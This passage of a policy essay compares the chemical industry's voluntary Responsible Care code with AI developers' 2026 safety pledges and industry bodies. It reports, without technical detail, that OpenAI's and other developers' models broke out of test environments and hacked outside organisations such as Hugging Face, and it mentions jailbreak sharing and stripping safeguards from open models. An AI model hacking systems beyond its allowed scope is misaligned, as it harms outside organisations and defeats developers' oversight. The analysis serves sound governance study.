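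There is no sign of customers abandoning AI, either. Navigator Research found that 56 per cent of Americans used it at least weekly in October, seven points more than in December, and that 35 per cent of those who viewed AI unfavourably still used it. But use is a poor measure of trust, because even before July Morning Consult had found people using AI more while trusting it less. Overall use also can't show whether some customers moved from one developer to another. No figures link the break-in to higher insurance premiums or refusals of cover for other AI companies.

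### Experiments on blaming one AI for another

Experiments can isolate the effect of a failure more easily than studies of real events, because researchers can compare people who were shown the failure with people who were not. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. People read about a mistake by an AI system or a human in a public service, such as allocating government benefits, and then judged how likely another AI system or another human was to fail. They generalised more from one AI system to another than from one person to another. Longoni and colleagues suggest that people see AI systems as an out-group whose members are much the same, while they expect humans to differ.

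In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) tested moral judgements instead of expectations of error. In their first experiment, with 720 participants, a chatbot or a human assistant behaved immorally. Participants thought worse of the offender and of its whole group (all chatbots or all human assistants), and the size of this spillover to the group did not differ significantly between the two. In the second experiment, with 684 participants, the offender had a name. The spillover persisted when the offender was an AI but disappeared when it was a human.

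The second result is discouraging. It suggests that giving an AI system its own brand name would not be enough to protect the company behind it.

But participants had only just learned that name, whereas hundreds of millions of people have used ChatGPT and formed opinions of it. Both experiments also compared AI systems with humans, not one AI company with another. They make it plausible that people who heard about OpenAI's models thought worse of Claude or Gemini, but they don't show how large any such effect was or whether it outlasted the news.

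### How the other companies responded

Other companies' reactions are also evidence, because companies behave differently when they expect to share the blame. At first, some distanced themselves from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that within three days of OpenAI's disclosure, executives elsewhere in the industry were publicly demanding more details, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the company was still investigating.

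Companies acted jointly almost immediately, largely to head off regulation. On 24 July, companies including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta published a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI and Google signed later. On 27 July, dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to build open tools for cyber defence. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, interprets both moves as an attempt to prevent a crackdown.

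The feared spillover was unusual because OpenAI's models were closed and the companies were worried about open ones. Their fear had some basis, since open models were only months behind and can sometimes be stripped of their safeguards. They also had an earlier reason to worry, because Axios had reported on 20 July, the day before OpenAI admitted its part, that the Trump administration was considering a ban on leading Chinese models. The incident gave the alliance a good argument for open models, because Hugging Face said it had detected the intrusion only by using a Chinese open-weight model, after a closed one refused to help.

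Anthropic joined neither effort. Amodei said in a separate statement that he had never advocated a ban on open models, and he called for government testing of every model above a certain level of capability, open or closed. This set Anthropic apart from its competitors on policy, but it had much less room to do so on safety, because it announced its own break-ins two days after Perrigo's article. A developer would be unwise to claim it is safer than a rival if it suspects it has the same weakness.

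OpenAI, whose models broke in, had an interest in presenting the problem as a common one. In its August account, it calls the incident a "warning shot" for the world as well as for itself, and predicts that many other developers' models will soon have comparable abilities, which may be true. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the following day OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 others published a joint letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The letter warned of hackers who use AI, although the summer's break-ins had come from the developers' own tests. Industry-wide safety pledges followed in September.

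### Whether famous brands keep AI companies apart

Unlike most chemical companies, AI developers sell directly to the public, and users distinguish between their products. Among American adults who had used generative AI in the past month, 33.7 per cent preferred ChatGPT and 18.2 per cent preferred Google's Gemini, according to YouGov (2026). Well-known brands should make it easier to reward or punish a particular company, which is one of Barnett and King's conditions for a certificate to be worth having.

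But users mostly learn from a product how well it works. Somebody who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini every day may have a firm view about which writes better, but no idea which company does more to contain its models during testing. Dow's neighbours in Canada could at least see and smell the plant, whereas hardly anyone outside an AI company can observe its test environments. Even Anthropic missed three break-ins until it looked for them. Distinct brands didn't protect the other German carmakers after the Volkswagen scandal either. Buyers could tell a BMW from a Volkswagen, but they could not inspect the emissions software, and sales of both fell.

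## What chemical firms did under a code nobody enforced

Outsiders who can't inspect a company's safety work have to rely on what the company reports about itself. For more than a decade after it began, Responsible Care relied on members to rate themselves from 1 to 6 each year, and nobody outside the company had to check the ratings. King and Lenox note that members set their own pace, but the ACC expected them to report continued progress.

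Members also sent in yearly figures for their emissions and waste, but Responsible Care's *Pollution Prevention Code* (1990) did not require supporting documents. Anyone could look up the emissions figures, because plants had to report the same ones to the TRI by law, but nobody could check a company's score of 5 for emergency planning this way.

The ACC did little about members who fell behind. By the end of the 1990s it had begun contacting companies whose progress looked slow and offering them help. In 1998 a member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

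### Two predictions

Scholars disagreed about whether a code like this could change behaviour without penalties, and King and Lenox used Responsible Care to test this. Optimists thought informal pressure might be enough. A chief executive whose company lagged would feel embarrassed in front of competitors, even in private, and the ACC held thousands of meetings a year. Managers may also come to share the values in the codes, such as the idea that a company remains responsible for its chemicals after they leave the plant. Members can learn from each other how to cut pollution more cheaply. All of this should help the worst performers most, because they have the most to learn.

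Pessimists expected companies to take advantage of the code. One danger is adverse selection, where poor performers join a scheme because membership hides their record. Another is moral hazard, where members cut their effort once membership protects them from scrutiny. Even a company that signs in good faith may later spend the money meant for compliance on other things, because nobody is checking.

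Either problem would leave members dirtier than non-members, so we can't distinguish them by comparing the two groups at a single point in time. We need to know how dirty companies were when they joined and how that changed afterwards. Even then, a dirty membership isn't proof of bad faith, because companies with poor records have the most to gain both from hiding them and from learning how to improve them.

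### Which firms belonged

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of these firms were members in 1990, and 160 by 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

To compare plants fairly, King and Lenox weighted each chemical in the TRI by its toxicity, based on how large an accidental spill must be to require an emergency report under federal law. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. Then, for each narrow branch of the industry in each year, they estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit. A plant's score is how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. The score therefore compares a large fertilizer plant with other large fertilizer plants.

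On this measure, members were dirtier than non-members when the programme began. They also tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry, to be larger and more dependent on chemicals, and to have better-known names (business students had told King and Lenox which ones they recognised). King and Lenox report these effects as coefficients from a probit model, which relates a firm's characteristics to its probability of being a member, and the percentages here are worked out from those coefficients. In 1990 that probability was about 8.6 per cent for the sample as a whole. For a firm starting at that level, a score one standard deviation dirtier (a typical distance from the average) raises the probability to about 12 per cent. The firm's branch of the industry had a larger effect, since working in a branch one standard deviation dirtier raises the probability to about 20 per cent.

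This is weaker evidence of adverse selection than it may seem. The ACC imposed the code on an existing association, so most of the founding members had joined before the code existed. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data, 89 per cent of the yearly observations of member plants come from firms that already belonged to the association in 1988 and 1989. King and Lenox themselves found no sign of dirty companies rushing to join after 1990 or clean ones leaving. They also note that members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

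### Whether members improved faster

The evidence for moral hazard is somewhat better. From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members on King and Lenox's relative score, by 0.045 points a year among firms and 0.021 among plants. These differences are small, since the standard deviation of a firm's yearly change was about 0.4. They were no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used fixed effects, which remove permanent differences between firms or plants by comparing each one only with itself over time. But that test was weak because it relied on the few companies that joined or left during those years.

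A longer comparison that adds 1987 to 1989 is more informative. It measures how much the yearly percentage fall in toxicity-weighted emissions increased after the programme started. The figures below, in percentage points a year, combine King and Lenox's coefficients.

| Comparison | Speed-up among non-members | Speed-up among members |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| Firms, each against its own past | 11.9 | 1.1 |
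| Plants | 13.1 | 5.7 |
| Plants, each against its own past | 19.3 | 10.7 |

The gap between members and non-members is statistically significant in every row. King and Lenox conclude that members were improving no faster than they had before. The figures for firms fit that conclusion, but the figures for plants suggest that members' improvement did speed up, by roughly half as much as non-members'.

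The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the gap doesn't mean that members were getting dirtier. If members looked dirty in 1990 only because they reported more carefully, they may have had fewer cheap improvements left to make, which could explain the gap. Membership, size and the other factors that King and Lenox measured explain only a small part of why some plants improved more than others. Emissions often drop suddenly when a plant installs new equipment and then hardly change for years.

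### Allowing for who chose to join

Companies choose whether to join, so members may differ from non-members in ways that also affect pollution. The programme would look less effective than it was if firms struggling to cut pollution joined to get help, and more effective than it was if firms that planned to cut pollution anyway joined to get the credit.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this problem with instrumental variables. An instrumental variable makes a firm more likely to join but affects pollution at the plant in question only through membership. Researchers can use it to isolate differences in membership that are unrelated to how hard it is to cut pollution at the plant.

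Gamper-Rabindran and Finger drew some of their instruments from a firm's other plants. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow has then paid part of the cost of complying with Responsible Care, so joining becomes more attractive. If it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. But the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to change anything in Louisiana, so if pollution there then rises or falls, membership is the likely cause. This doesn't work for firms with a single plant, so for the full sample they used other facts, such as whether the firm had belonged to the association before the programme began.

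In an early draft of the study, an ordinary regression showed members' air pollution per employee to be roughly a quarter higher than non-members', but after the correction the gap was only about 5 per cent and not statistically significant. The plausible values ranged from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase, so even the most favourable would mean the programme had achieved very little. Some shorter blocks of years showed increases of 7 to 9 per cent, but these were significant only by a lenient standard.

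The final version, published in 2013, is much less favourable to Responsible Care. It covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms, again from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable non-member plants, and its pollution intensity by 15.1 per cent. Plants in the sample cut their pollution by about 4 per cent a year on average, so joining would have cancelled nearly four years of average reductions.

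I would put less weight on the 15.9 per cent than on the failure to find any improvement.

The same researchers, using similar methods on the same years, estimated the effect on pollution per employee at about 5 per cent and then at about 15 per cent, so its size evidently depends on the sample and other choices. The instruments could also mislead. A firm that belonged to a trade association before 1989 may have preferred lobbying to cleaning up, in which case that preference would explain its later pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no sign of this problem in their statistical tests, but they acknowledge that no test can prove an instrument valid.

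The draft's estimates for different kinds of plant give the optimists a little support. Some of the dirtiest plants may have improved, as we would expect if members shared good practice with laggards, though membership did the most harm at plants that had been relatively clean. But the estimates show clear improvements in only about 1 per cent of the yearly observations of member plants, and clear increases in pollution in about a third.

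The ACC could truthfully have cited much more favourable figures. Members' average pollution per employee fell by 11.8 per cent a year between 1990 and 2000, against 2.6 per cent for non-members. A few extremely dirty plants dominate averages like these, which is probably why the averages look so much better than the plant-by-plant comparison.

### Whether non-members benefited

These studies all compare members with non-members, so they would miss any benefit that spread to the whole industry. Non-members did improve faster after 1990, and Responsible Care might have helped them. Its codes called on members to check the environmental performance of their suppliers and customers, and to train them where necessary. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may also have drawn activists' and others' attention to companies that had not joined. If so, it could have reduced pollution overall even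 though its own members lagged.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger accept that new pollution-control techniques could have spread to non-members, but they think members would have benefited more because members shared their best practices with each other. This is a good answer about technology, but it doesn't address the possibility that outside pressure shifted from members to non-members. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, so the speed-up may have had nothing to do with Responsible Care. Researchers can't settle the matter because there was no similar chemical industry without a code to use as a comparison.

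### Fewer accidents

Responsible Care seems to have done better on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. They counted work-related accidents that caused at least one death or three hospitalisations, which companies must report to the federal workplace safety agency. Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But members' plants were also larger and more polluting, and their owners had chosen to join.

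To correct for that choice, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the share of a firm's toxic emissions made up of hazardous air pollutants, which federal law already required it to cut. A firm with a high share could join Responsible Care at little extra cost. Equipment that cleans exhaust gases does not stop a worker falling or a tank exploding, so the share should affect accidents only through membership. They estimated how many accidents members' plants would have had with and without the programme.

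| Accidents per 100 member plants a year | Without membership | With membership | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | −2.99 |
| Accidents involving process safety or breaches related to the codes | 6.70 | 0.95 | −5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.60 |

These figures imply that membership prevented 69 per cent of all reportable accidents and 86 per cent of those most closely related to the codes. The reductions in the first two rows are significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the one for fatal accidents is not significant.

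The estimates are too large to take literally. If they were right, members without the programme would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members actually had. The second row also contradicts the first, because process safety and code-related accidents are a subset of all accidents, so members could not have had more of them than accidents in total. With only 304 accidents in the data, the model is evidently imprecise.

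Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also tried a simpler method, matching members' plants with similar non-member plants, and estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. This would be a fall of a little under a third from the members' actual rate, which is more believable and still worth about $180 million a year in avoided losses. The benefit may not have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, applied a similar model to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction, perhaps because the rest of the industry had caught up.

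### Why safety and pollution came apart

Members filled in the same kind of form for both codes, met the same competitors at the same meetings and faced no penalties under either. The lack of penalties therefore can't by itself explain why accidents fell and pollution did not.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran look instead at who gains and who pays. An explosion wrecks the company's own equipment, injures its staff and exposes it to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Property damage alone averaged about $26 million per accident in the studies they cite. Prevention can be fairly cheap, because much of it consists of managers being attentive, and workers have good reason to cooperate. Cutting emissions, by contrast, usually means redesigning a process or buying equipment to treat the waste. The people who breathe the cleaner air don't pay for it, and several of the chemicals in the TRI were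 not regulated, so the company might get no return on what it spent.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that a company may need a code even when safety is already in its interest, because senior managers neglect safety when they are under pressure to produce more and spend less. They cite BP's Texas City refinery, where investigators linked a deadly explosion in 2005 to cost-cutting and poor oversight by executives. Responsible Care made chief executives sign a yearly report and made plants audit themselves, and executives from leading firms put pressure on laggards at quarterly regional meetings. These measures could remind managers of safety goals they shared but had overlooked, though reminders do much less good when the company profits from neglecting safety.

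By the same reasoning, a voluntary code for AI developers should work best against failures that hurt the developer, such as the theft of its models, and worst against harm to people outside the company. The chemical accident data cover harm at work, so they can't show whether Responsible Care made a second Bhopal less likely. Disasters that large are also too rare for anyone to estimate the code's effect on them statistically.

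### Calling the plants

Members had also promised to be open. The community awareness code required each plant to give interested people convenient ways to learn about its operations, and Robert Roland, a former president of the association, said it was asking the public to track its members, not to trust them. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Groups, a network of American campaign groups, tested this by telephoning 192 plants run by members and asking nine questions. According to Li and colleagues, 58 per cent responded, and only 17 per cent of those answered every question.

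*Trust Us, Don't Track Us* (LaPlante, 1998) describes a second attempt, in which callers tried to put seven questions to 187 plants. They asked for the person the company had named as its contact under the federal right-to-know law. The questions included which chemicals that might cause cancer workers were exposed to, and whether there had been any transport accidents in the past five years. At 39 per cent of the plants, callers tried repeatedly but never reached anyone who could answer. Another 18 per cent answered none of the questions, 21 per cent answered some and 22 per cent answered all. A contact in Georgia laughed and said, "You're kidding, right?", while a company in New Hampshire was friendly and posted extra material.

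The campaigners were not neutral, since they wanted a law that would force companies to disclose more about their use of chemicals, and the association was lobbying against it. They chose the plants with the largest toxic releases in each state, and some of their questions went beyond what the code clearly required. They called only members, so the survey can't show whether members were less open than other chemical companies. But they scored the answers generously, counting partial answers as full ones and not checking whether they were true. The promise of openness also didn't depend on what other companies did, so a plant where nobody would answer any question reflected badly on that promise.

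LaPlante also cites an international union survey in which 35 per cent of the union employees contacted had never heard of Responsible Care. Managers are unlikely to have used the programme to spread new values to employees who didn't know it existed.

By 2002 the association had stopped defending the original arrangement. Terry Yosie, its vice president for Responsible Care, wrote in response to Lenox's research that the programme was taking this and other criticism seriously, and he pointed to its overhaul that year (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

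## AI industry bodies and pledges without enforcement power

Frontier AI developers have an industry association and several sets of joint safety commitments, but so far none has a stated penalty for a company that breaks its commitments. The table compares the three that existed by December 2026 and one still being planned at that time.

| Arrangement | Who belongs | What companies promise | Who checks | What happens on a breach |
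|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Safety reviews, support for outside research, a part in the Forum's work | The Forum, on admission | No stated penalty |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (September 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Controls on their own models, with four layers of oversight | Company staff, an auditor the company hires, a board committee | No stated penalty |
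| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning it | Common standards for testing and for reporting incidents | Outside auditors whom the authority would certify | Not yet set out |
| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | Contributors include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI | Ten broad principles | Nobody | No penalty |

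### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, as The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023) reported. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum's list of announcements shows no other new member up to February 2026. Unlike the ACC, the Forum does not lobby. Its members fund it through fees, and their representatives make up its board, according to the Forum's *Our mission*.

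The ACC imposed its code on companies that already belonged, whereas the Frontier Model Forum sets conditions for joining. A 2024 version of the Forum's *Membership* requires applicants to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks. They must also show that they support outside evaluations and that their safety reviews could delay or suspend a model's release. These are still conditions about procedures. A company could meet the last one with a review process that had never delayed a release, and the criteria mention no penalty for a member that later lets its process weaken.

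The Frontier Model Forum's most concrete achievement is an agreement its members signed in March 2025. *FMF Information Sharing* lists the three kinds of information it covers: flaws in models' safeguards, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities such as offensive hacking. The agreement allows members to share this information but does not require them to. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards). They had also used what they learned to develop guidance on requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum gave no figures for each company's contribution.

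Keeping the exchange confidential makes sense, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But it means outsiders can't tell whether one member supplies most of the material and another none. They can't find out, for instance, whether OpenAI told the other members about its agents' use of the German wiki during the weeks it said nothing in public.

### The White House commitment

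On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment, a document of under 400 words. According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, each company promises internal controls to monitor its models and stop them from hacking other systems in unintended ways. An internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board are supposed to make sure the controls work.

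Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the accord and circulated the draft, according to press reports collected in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The idea came from a conversation with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner the week before. Chemical companies also wrote their own code, but they spent well over a year on the details, and in Canada they sent the drafts to a panel that included their critics.

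Trump called the document "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company checks itself and chooses its own auditor. No signatory has to review another's work, although xAI's Elon Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework", according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

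On 3 December the companies agreed to the first deadlines, with SpaceX, xAI's parent, taking xAI's place. By the end of the month, each would form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it planned to introduce the controls. By the end of January 2027, each would have "minimum internal standards" in place and would "aim" for its board committee to have met, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. No one knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

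Outsiders can still check some of this. In January they can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company without one will have to explain why. On paper, the Joint Commitment has about two months between its signing and its date for hiring auditors, while American chemical companies took some sixteen years to move from their bylaw to compulsory certification. Its weakness, like that of the old pollution code, is that each company sets its own standards for the controls.

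### The planned authority and the King's principles

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would do more. It grew out of a July proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). They modelled it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

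*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September that the companies were going ahead without the government and hoped to launch by early 2027. Nobody had said what the authority could do to a company that ignored it.

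The Dumfries House Principles are much looser. King Charles brought AI leaders together in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions, ran confidential talks over the autumn. One principle is that "prudence at the frontier is common sense". Others call for AI to be honest by design and for its benefits to be shared fairly. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) explains that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system.

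It would be hard to prove that any company had breached a duty of prudence. A few of the attached "practical implications" are more specific, including a right to appeal to a human against the most serious decisions involving AI, in fields such as health and justice. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) suggests that campaigners could quote such lines against a company that removed the right to appeal; this is probably the most the principles can do.

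### How well companies kept earlier promises

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight commitments from AI companies, and 16 companies eventually signed. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and graded each company on its public disclosures. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

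A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because the scheme gives credit only for what companies disclose, and they have reasons to keep their security arrangements private. Some effort is likely, since theft of the weights would also hurt the developer. The scores are a better measure of compliance where companies promised disclosure itself, as in the commitment to report publicly on what models can do. They also show how little readers could learn from the list of signatories, since the company that scored 83 per cent had made the same promises as companies that scored far lower.

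The second set of pledges dates from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025. Four more signed later. By METR's count, twelve companies had published a framework by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos, 2025) graded those twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. A low score is evidence of a thin plan but not of a broken promise, because the companies had never agreed to those criteria. Failing to publish a framework at all comes much closer to breaking the promise made in Seoul.

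The known consequences have been mild. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, some weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Sixty British parliamentarians later signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them.

### Anthropic rewrites its own rule

A company can change the rules it sets for itself, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In version 3.0, published in February 2026, it no longer made that promise unconditionally. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take regardless of what its competitors do from stricter ones that it thinks the whole industry should adopt. It also promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports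 on the risks from its models, some of them with outside review.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It said its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly and had become more interested in competitiveness. More capable models would require some security that one company could not achieve alone. If careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

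This last argument is serious, and it is a version of the commons problem that chemical companies faced. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause is tested only when pausing would set the company back. Outsiders who had relied on the promise learned that it depended on what other companies did. To its credit, Anthropic announced the change openly and gave its reasons. It will grade its own progress on the roadmap, much as chemical companies filled in the ACC's yearly form, but it has promised to do so publicly.

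Anthropic's reasoning also supports a rule that binds all the developers at once, which none of the four arrangements in the table yet provides.

### Could membership hide a careless developer?

The chemical studies give two reasons to worry, adverse selection and moral hazard. The Forum shows little sign of adverse selection. Its founders were already among the most active companies in safety research, and it asks applicants for evidence. The Joint Commitment is easier to abuse. In September, signing it required nothing of a company, so one with no controls could have signed as readily as one with a large safety team.

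OpenAI had been a member of the Forum for three years when its models broke into Hugging Face. Months earlier, according to a *New York Times* report that Duball cites, OpenAI had ignored its staff's concerns about the cybersecurity of its models. So a company can belong to the Forum, which requires members to have review processes, and still override or neglect its own reviewers. One case can't establish moral hazard, which would mean that membership made OpenAI less careful than it would otherwise have been.

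The signatures on the Joint Commitment could also act as the "smoke screen" that King and Lenox described. New Vision reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all admitted by then that their models had hacked outside organisations. All six signatories then made the same promise to prevent such hacking. Outsiders can't tell from the signatures alone which companies have fixed their test environments.

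AI has nothing like the TRI, which let researchers compare chemical companies, members and non-members alike. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The state is due to publish yearly summaries from 2027, but these will be anonymous and aggregated, so researchers won't be able to use them to compare developers. Even with better data, researchers would have hardly any American frontier developers to use as a comparison group, since nearly all of them have joined an industry body or pledge.

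Judging by the chemical industry's record, companies are most likely to keep promises that protect themselves. By that standard, the Forum's exchange of information about jailbreaks and threats is the most promising item in the table, because it helps participating developers protect their own models. The promise to stop models from breaking into other people's systems is more doubtful, because much of the harm falls on outsiders. Lawsuits may make developers bear some of it, and OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in.

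### Who stays outside

Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI take part in all four arrangements. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Forum, and Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the Joint Commitment was agreed, but neither company signed it. Nvidia signed it but does not belong to the Forum.

xAI's position is similar to Nvidia's but has a longer history. It signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and published a draft framework around the deadline. It then missed its own date for the final version, which appeared in August 2025. When the European Union asked companies to sign a code of practice for general-purpose AI that summer, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, while Meta refused the whole code. Developers can evidently pick the promises that suit them, which members of the ACC could not do once the code became a condition of membership.

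Chinese developers are almost entirely absent, although some would probably meet the Forum's capability requirement, though perhaps not its other requirements. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year, and the best Chinese models are only months behind the leaders. Zhipu, a Chinese company, signed the Seoul commitments but was not among the twelve companies with a framework. In December 2024, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers signed a separate set of safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance.

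Many of these companies release open-weight models. Once anyone can download a model and strip out its safeguards, its developer's promise to monitor it means much less. If the public blames "AI" in general for an accident, the Forum's members will suffer for the mistakes of companies they have no influence over, as Canadian chemical producers once complained of doing, so they have a selfish reason to help outsiders. The Forum's plan to try sharing information with other frontier companies is a sensible first step, although the sharing had not begun when the Forum announced the plan in February.

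### A small club

Six members can put more pressure on each other than 180 can. If all the firms in an industry were the same size and outsiders blamed them equally for an accident, each of the ACC's 180 members in 1990 would have borne about 0.6 per cent of the reputational damage, while each of six AI developers would bear about 17 per cent. Each AI developer therefore has far more reason to complain about a careless competitor. It is also more likely to know about the carelessness, because staff move between the companies. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", had previously worked at OpenAI.

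The same closeness makes collusion easier. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and The Straits Times quotes him asking whose interests the rules would protect. Cohere competes with those companies, but the worry is reasonable. Three rich developers could write testing standards that a smaller rival can't afford. They could also quietly agree on standards that all of them could easily meet.

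Competition law complicates even honest cooperation. In September Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development, and Sam Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him. Yet part of antitrust authorities' job is to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, whatever the motive. The Forum designed its information-sharing to comply with antitrust law, which is manageable when the subject is jailbreaks. A binding pact to delay models would be much harder to defend without a government's approval, which is one reason the loss of federal oversight matters to the planned authority.

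Peer pressure probably works best when one company is clearly behind the rest. It is less likely to work on a fault that most of the group shares, and at least half of the Joint Commitment's signatories had admitted to break-ins by their own models. The chief executive of a company that has made such an admission will be slow to demand that a competitor face consequences.

### The case for starting with promises

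Defenders of industry bodies can point first to the sharing of technical knowledge. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, credits the Forum with a key role in developing frontier safety frameworks (Meserole, in *Annual Letter from the Executive Director*). Stelling and colleagues' scores suggest that companies still have plenty to learn from each other. The highest score was 35 per cent, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent, without a regulator having to invent anything.

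They can also point to speed, since the companies signed the Joint Commitment ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, while Congress was at an impasse. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the commitment a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The best argument for voluntary standards is that they can become law. The Joint Commitment ends by suggesting that it may make sense to codify its steps over time, and this has already happened to part of the Seoul commitments. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines if they don't. A company can still change its framework, but it must publish the new version and justify the change.

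In a longer example from the chemical industry, the ACC adopted a Security Code in June 2002, after the September 11 attacks. Members had to assess each site's vulnerability to attack, make improvements, and have outsiders such as local emergency services confirm the improvements. In 2006 Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security to regulate security at high-risk chemical plants. The department's 2007 rules also required vulnerability assessments and site security plans, and the law allowed the department to accept suitable private programmes as an alternative. By then ACC members had several years' practice, and the government had a working model to build on.

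Critics, however, can argue that the ACC's voluntary code gave opponents of legislation an alternative to cite. When the ACC adopted the code, the Senate was considering a bill by Jon Corzine that would have imposed security duties on chemical plants and pushed them towards less dangerous processes. A committee approved the bill unanimously in July 2002, but the industry then lobbied against it, and it never reached a vote of the full Senate. Binding rules took almost five more years.

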